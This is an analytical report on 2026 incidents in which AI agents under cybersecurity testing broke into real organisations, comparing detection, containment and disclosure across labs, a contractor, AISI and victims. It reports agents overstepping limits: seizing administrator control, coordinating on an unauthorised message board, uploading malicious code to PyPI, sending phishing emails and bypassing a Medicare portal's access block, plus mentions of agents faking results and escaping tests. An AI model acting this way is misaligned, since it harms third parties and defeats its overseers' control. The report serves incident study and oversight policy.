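OpenAI had received two warnings before this. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity, which staff traced to an ExploitGym run, but the people on call advised that the run could continue. On 5 July, after a second alert, staff found that agents had taken administrator-level control of an internal software service. They took the service offline and told the software's maker about the weakness the next day, then resumed testing on 7 July. The leaders responsible for handling incidents did not yet understand how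 significant the agents' behaviour was, according to OpenAI's August technical report.

Hugging Face detected the break-in itself, using a language model to sort through security alerts. It removed the intruder, reported the intrusion to law enforcement and told the public on 16 July, although it didn't know whose model was responsible. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that the company first tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, but their providers' safety filters blocked the requests. It then ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines and worked through more than 17,000 logged events in hours. GLM-5.2 is an open-weight model, so its developer could no longer control how it was used.

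On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data. Two days later another alert showed that agents were attacking OpenAI's own research systems, and about five and a half hours after that, staff began shutting down the ExploitGym runs. On 20 July they found Hugging Face passwords and keys among files the agents had stored, and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) also recounts that Hugging Face had already replaced two of them. Hugging Face's investigators had also found the name of an OpenAI server. The two companies compared their findings and worked out that they were investigating the same incident.

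Hugging Face could remove the agents from its own systems, but only OpenAI could stop them altogether. OpenAI kept using ExploitGym for six days after the attack on Hugging Face ended. It stopped all training and use of the research model on 25 July.

### Did it help that the victim was a separate company?

Hugging Face disclosed the attack five days before OpenAI did, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Separate ownership probably led to earlier disclosure, because Hugging Face had its own users to warn and no reason to protect the lab responsible, which it couldn't identify. If OpenAI had owned Hugging Face, security staff might have matched the stolen keys sooner, but a subsidiary would have been much less likely to call the police about an intrusion that turned out to come from its parent's models.

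OpenAI's handling of the 5 July alert suggests how a company may respond when an incident has no outside victim. Agents had taken over an important internal service. OpenAI told the software's maker but didn't publish the details until August, in its account of the Hugging Face attack. The comparison is imperfect because the earlier incident exposed no other company's data, and firms rarely announce such incidents. OpenAI would have discovered some of the agents' activity without Hugging Face, since its own monitoring tool raised the 19 July alert.

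OpenAI later let three outside researchers investigate, two from METR, which evaluates AI models independently, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, say they spent a total of six days at OpenAI and that, except where they noted it, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. They found that about 1,200 agents had used an unauthorised message board between 7 and 13 July. OpenAI had defined that period as the incident, according to Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Both of the earlier alerts fell outside it, so the public mostly has to rely on OpenAI's own account of how it responded to them.

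### One contractor and four labs

OpenAI's announcement on 21 July prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. On 23 July it stopped all its hacking tests and began reviewing 141,006 runs. By 24 July it had found three incidents, the earliest from April, in which Claude models had entered real organisations' systems. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) confirms that all three involved a test environment run by Irregular, an outside contractor. Anthropic told Irregular and began contacting the victims on 27 July. The two organisations it reached had not noticed the intrusions.

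In one of the incidents, Claude uploaded malicious code to PyPI, a public software library. PyPI's security system removed the code after about an hour, by which time 15 real computers had run it. An outside organisation contained part of the harm quickly, but apparently without learning that an AI lab's test had caused it.

Anthropic and Irregular both made wrong assumptions about the tests. Anthropic thought the environment had no internet connection and told Claude so in its instructions. Anthropic blames a misunderstanding between the two companies and says neither knew the connection was open. Irregular had invented a company for Claude to attack and thought no real business used the name, but its check missed a little-known website. Claude reached that website and, given its instructions, had reason to treat it as part of the exercise. Irregular has since promised a clearer process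 for agreeing on each test's setup with customers, which suggests the old process left room for this kind of confusion.

Other labs had used Irregular too. OpenAI (2026) says Irregular told it on 29 July that an OpenAI model had broken into a real website with the same name as a fictional target. In early August, Mann reported in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* that Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 had entered a company's systems and changed them. Meta then confirmed the incident to Fortune (2026) and blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular (The Star, *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*, 2026), but wouldn't give NPR (2026) more details. Google confirmed only in September that Gemini had hacked three companies in May during a test that Irregular ran, according to Willison (2026).

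Several labs depended on one company for testing, which is a problem of horizontal concentration. Suppose any contractor has a 10% chance of leaving a connection open by mistake. If four labs each hire a different contractor, there is a 34% chance that at least one lab is affected, but only a 0.01% chance that all four are. If they share a contractor, there is a 10% chance that all four are affected. Sharing a contractor therefore makes simultaneous failures more likely, but the average number of affected labs is 0.4 either way. A shared contractor can also pass a warning from one lab to another, as Irregular did when it alerted OpenAI two days after hearing from Anthropic.

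Irregular should also have had the best chance of noticing the problem. Anthropic found six bad runs among the 141,006 it reviewed, or about one in 23,500. At that rate, a lab that read the records of 5,000 runs would have a 19% chance of finding at least one bad run, while a contractor that read 20,000 runs from four labs would have a 57% chance. But the records are hard to review, because a hacking test consists of attacks, and ordinary security software flags nearly all of those attacks. Irregular says the bad behaviour usually began after hundreds of steps.

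Irregular was also slow to speak publicly. Its *Addressing Recent Incidents* says the company waited for its customers to comment "out of respect for their respective processes". A contractor that depends on labs for its income is less free to disclose their failures than Hugging Face was. Irregular traced the problem to a single test scenario, but Anthropic says its three incidents came from three different scenarios. The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* notes that Irregular did not say how many incidents there had been, and Google had not yet confirmed its own.

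The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, handled a similar problem faster. On 25 July it began a test in which it deliberately gave agents internet access. On 28 July its monitoring detected unusual data transfers, and it contained the activity within about an hour. It found 19 unauthorised actions, two by an OpenAI model and 17 by another lab's model. The Record reported that Anthropic's Mythos 5 had sent phishing emails to real software developers. AISI could act this quickly because it was monitoring the machines and could switch them off. It did not tell OpenAI until 3 August.

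### The Australian Medicare portal

On 18 June an OpenAI agent was researching medical spending for an internal test. When the Australian government's Medicare statistics portal blocked its access to some information, the agent found a way in and read files that weren't public. Neither OpenAI nor the government found evidence that it had seen patients' records.

Nobody noticed the Medicare case at the time. OpenAI found it after the Hugging Face attack, when it searched billions of old runs for similar behaviour, and had recorded it by 12 August. When OpenAI published its report on the attack on 26 August, it had known about the Medicare case for at least two weeks without telling the portal's owner. It told the Australian government on 10 September, and said it had spent the time "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way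 too long’*.

OpenAI sent its warning to an inbox where the public can report security problems. Staff at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, first saw it almost 36 hours later. The prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity coordinator learned of it nine days after OpenAI sent it, according to government documents described in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*. KBIA's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (2026) reports that officials weren't confident they understood what the agent had done until OpenAI briefed them on 22 September. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach two days later.

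The government closed the portal and moved its data to a safer system. It could have done this in August if OpenAI had told it then. Instead, a weakness that an AI agent had found in June apparently stayed open for at least 12 weeks, and a human hacker might have found it too. But the government's own monitoring should have caught the intrusion, and Albanese said an inquiry would examine why it hadn't, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

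This case also weakens the argument that separate organisations will notice one another's failures. Services Australia had good reason to report a break-in, as Hugging Face did, but it didn't know one had happened. The two organisations that Anthropic reached hadn't known either.

### Counting who noticed

The table treats each lab's tests with Irregular as one case.

| Case | First to detect it | Who could stop the agent | Notice | Where the delay arose |
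|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, 11–13 July | Hugging Face, within days | OpenAI | OpenAI told Hugging Face of its role on 20 July | OpenAI let testing continue after two alerts |
| Anthropic's tests with Irregular, from April | Anthropic, 23–24 July | Anthropic or Irregular | Anthropic began telling victims on 27 July | About three months before anyone checked the records |
| OpenAI's tests with Irregular, date not given | Irregular, by 29 July | OpenAI or Irregular | Irregular told OpenAI on 29 July | Not disclosed |
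| Meta's test with Irregular, date not given | Not disclosed | Meta or Irregular | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| Google's tests with Irregular, May | Not disclosed | Google or Irregular | Not disclosed | About four months before Google confirmed it |
| AISI's tests, 25–28 July | AISI, 28 July | AISI, or the labs | AISI told OpenAI on 3 August | Six days between detection and notice |
| Medicare portal, 18 June | OpenAI, by 12 August | OpenAI | OpenAI emailed on 10 September | Up to eight weeks to detect, at least four more to give notice |

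Labs detected the problem first in two of the seven cases, testers in two and the victim in one. Nobody has said who noticed first in the other two. The lab could presumably have stopped its own model in all seven cases, and an outside tester could have done so in five. Victims could only protect their own systems. Where the dates are known, the longest delays happened mostly because the lab and the tester had records of what the agents did but hadn't checked them.

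No published account credits a chip maker or compute provider with noticing a problem, although some of the agents' activity ran through commercial clouds. This isn't surprising, since a provider that doesn't read its customers' data would have trouble telling an authorised hacking test from one that has gone wrong.

Seven cases are too few to support firm conclusions, and they aren't independent. Four involved the same contractor. Two of the seven, Anthropic's tests with Irregular and the Medicare breach, came to light when the Hugging Face attack prompted the labs to review old runs.

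A larger problem is that the public only knows about incidents that someone chose to disclose or a journalist uncovered. METR has documented 44 incidents in which AI agents acted against their users' intentions, escaped from tests or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, and there may be many more. When an agent breaks into its own company's cloud, chip-design files or app, there may be no outside victim to report it. Suppose there were 40 incidents at fully integrated companies and 40 at companies that depend on outside firms. If the public learned of four at the integrated companies and 20 at the others, the integrated companies would look five times safer despite having had the same number of incidents.

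Google and Meta, the two more integrated companies in the table, said less than the others. Anthropic and OpenAI each published an account of their tests with Irregular six days after finding or hearing of the problem. Meta confirmed its incident after a press report, and Google confirmed its own about four months after it happened. This fits the worry about integrated companies, but it isn't clear when Google and Meta found out, and OpenAI, though less integrated, was slow to warn Australia.

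### What the companies changed

Anthropic concluded that its monitoring had missed "third-party evaluations above all". It paused outside hacking tests of unreleased models, then resumed them after asking every organisation that tests such models with reduced safeguards to follow a set of rules. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes these rules. By default, a test must have no internet access, and the tester must confirm this before each evaluation. The tester should also check beforehand that the task is solvable, since agents are more likely to stray when it isn't. The instructions should forbid the model to use the internet rather than tell it that no connection exists. During the test, a monitor should alert a person and end the run if the model goes outside the agreed limits.

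These rules would have addressed most of what went wrong at Irregular. Following them could have kept the connection closed and corrected the false instruction, and a monitor might have ended the runs once Claude had left the test. But the rules work only if testers follow them, and Anthropic doesn't say who will check that they do.

OpenAI promised to review how it and outside testers agree on internet access, monitoring and when to stop a test. It is also expanding its use of software that checks models' reasoning for signs of trouble, and aims to have staff notified within 30 minutes. If staff can't rule out a serious problem in the next 30 minutes, they are supposed to pause the work. OpenAI says this software would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That seems plausible, but staff had also received alerts on 27 June and 5 July, so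 a faster alert will help only if staff now respond differently.

Irregular said it would check fictional company names before every run, because someone may register a matching website after the test is designed. It also plans to have staff read more of the records and to agree in advance on how to share evidence with its customers.

The plans include much less about warning victims. OpenAI's new procedure covers notifying affected parties "where appropriate", and Anthropic's rules for testers set no deadline for notifying them. In an August letter, Senator Blunt Rochester's office (2026) called for federal disclosure obligations for such tests and said that "misconfigurations" with testing partners were unacceptable. If a legal deadline had started when the lab first identified the break-in, Services Australia could have been warned weeks earlier, though the deadline wouldn't have shortened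 the eight weeks before OpenAI looked.
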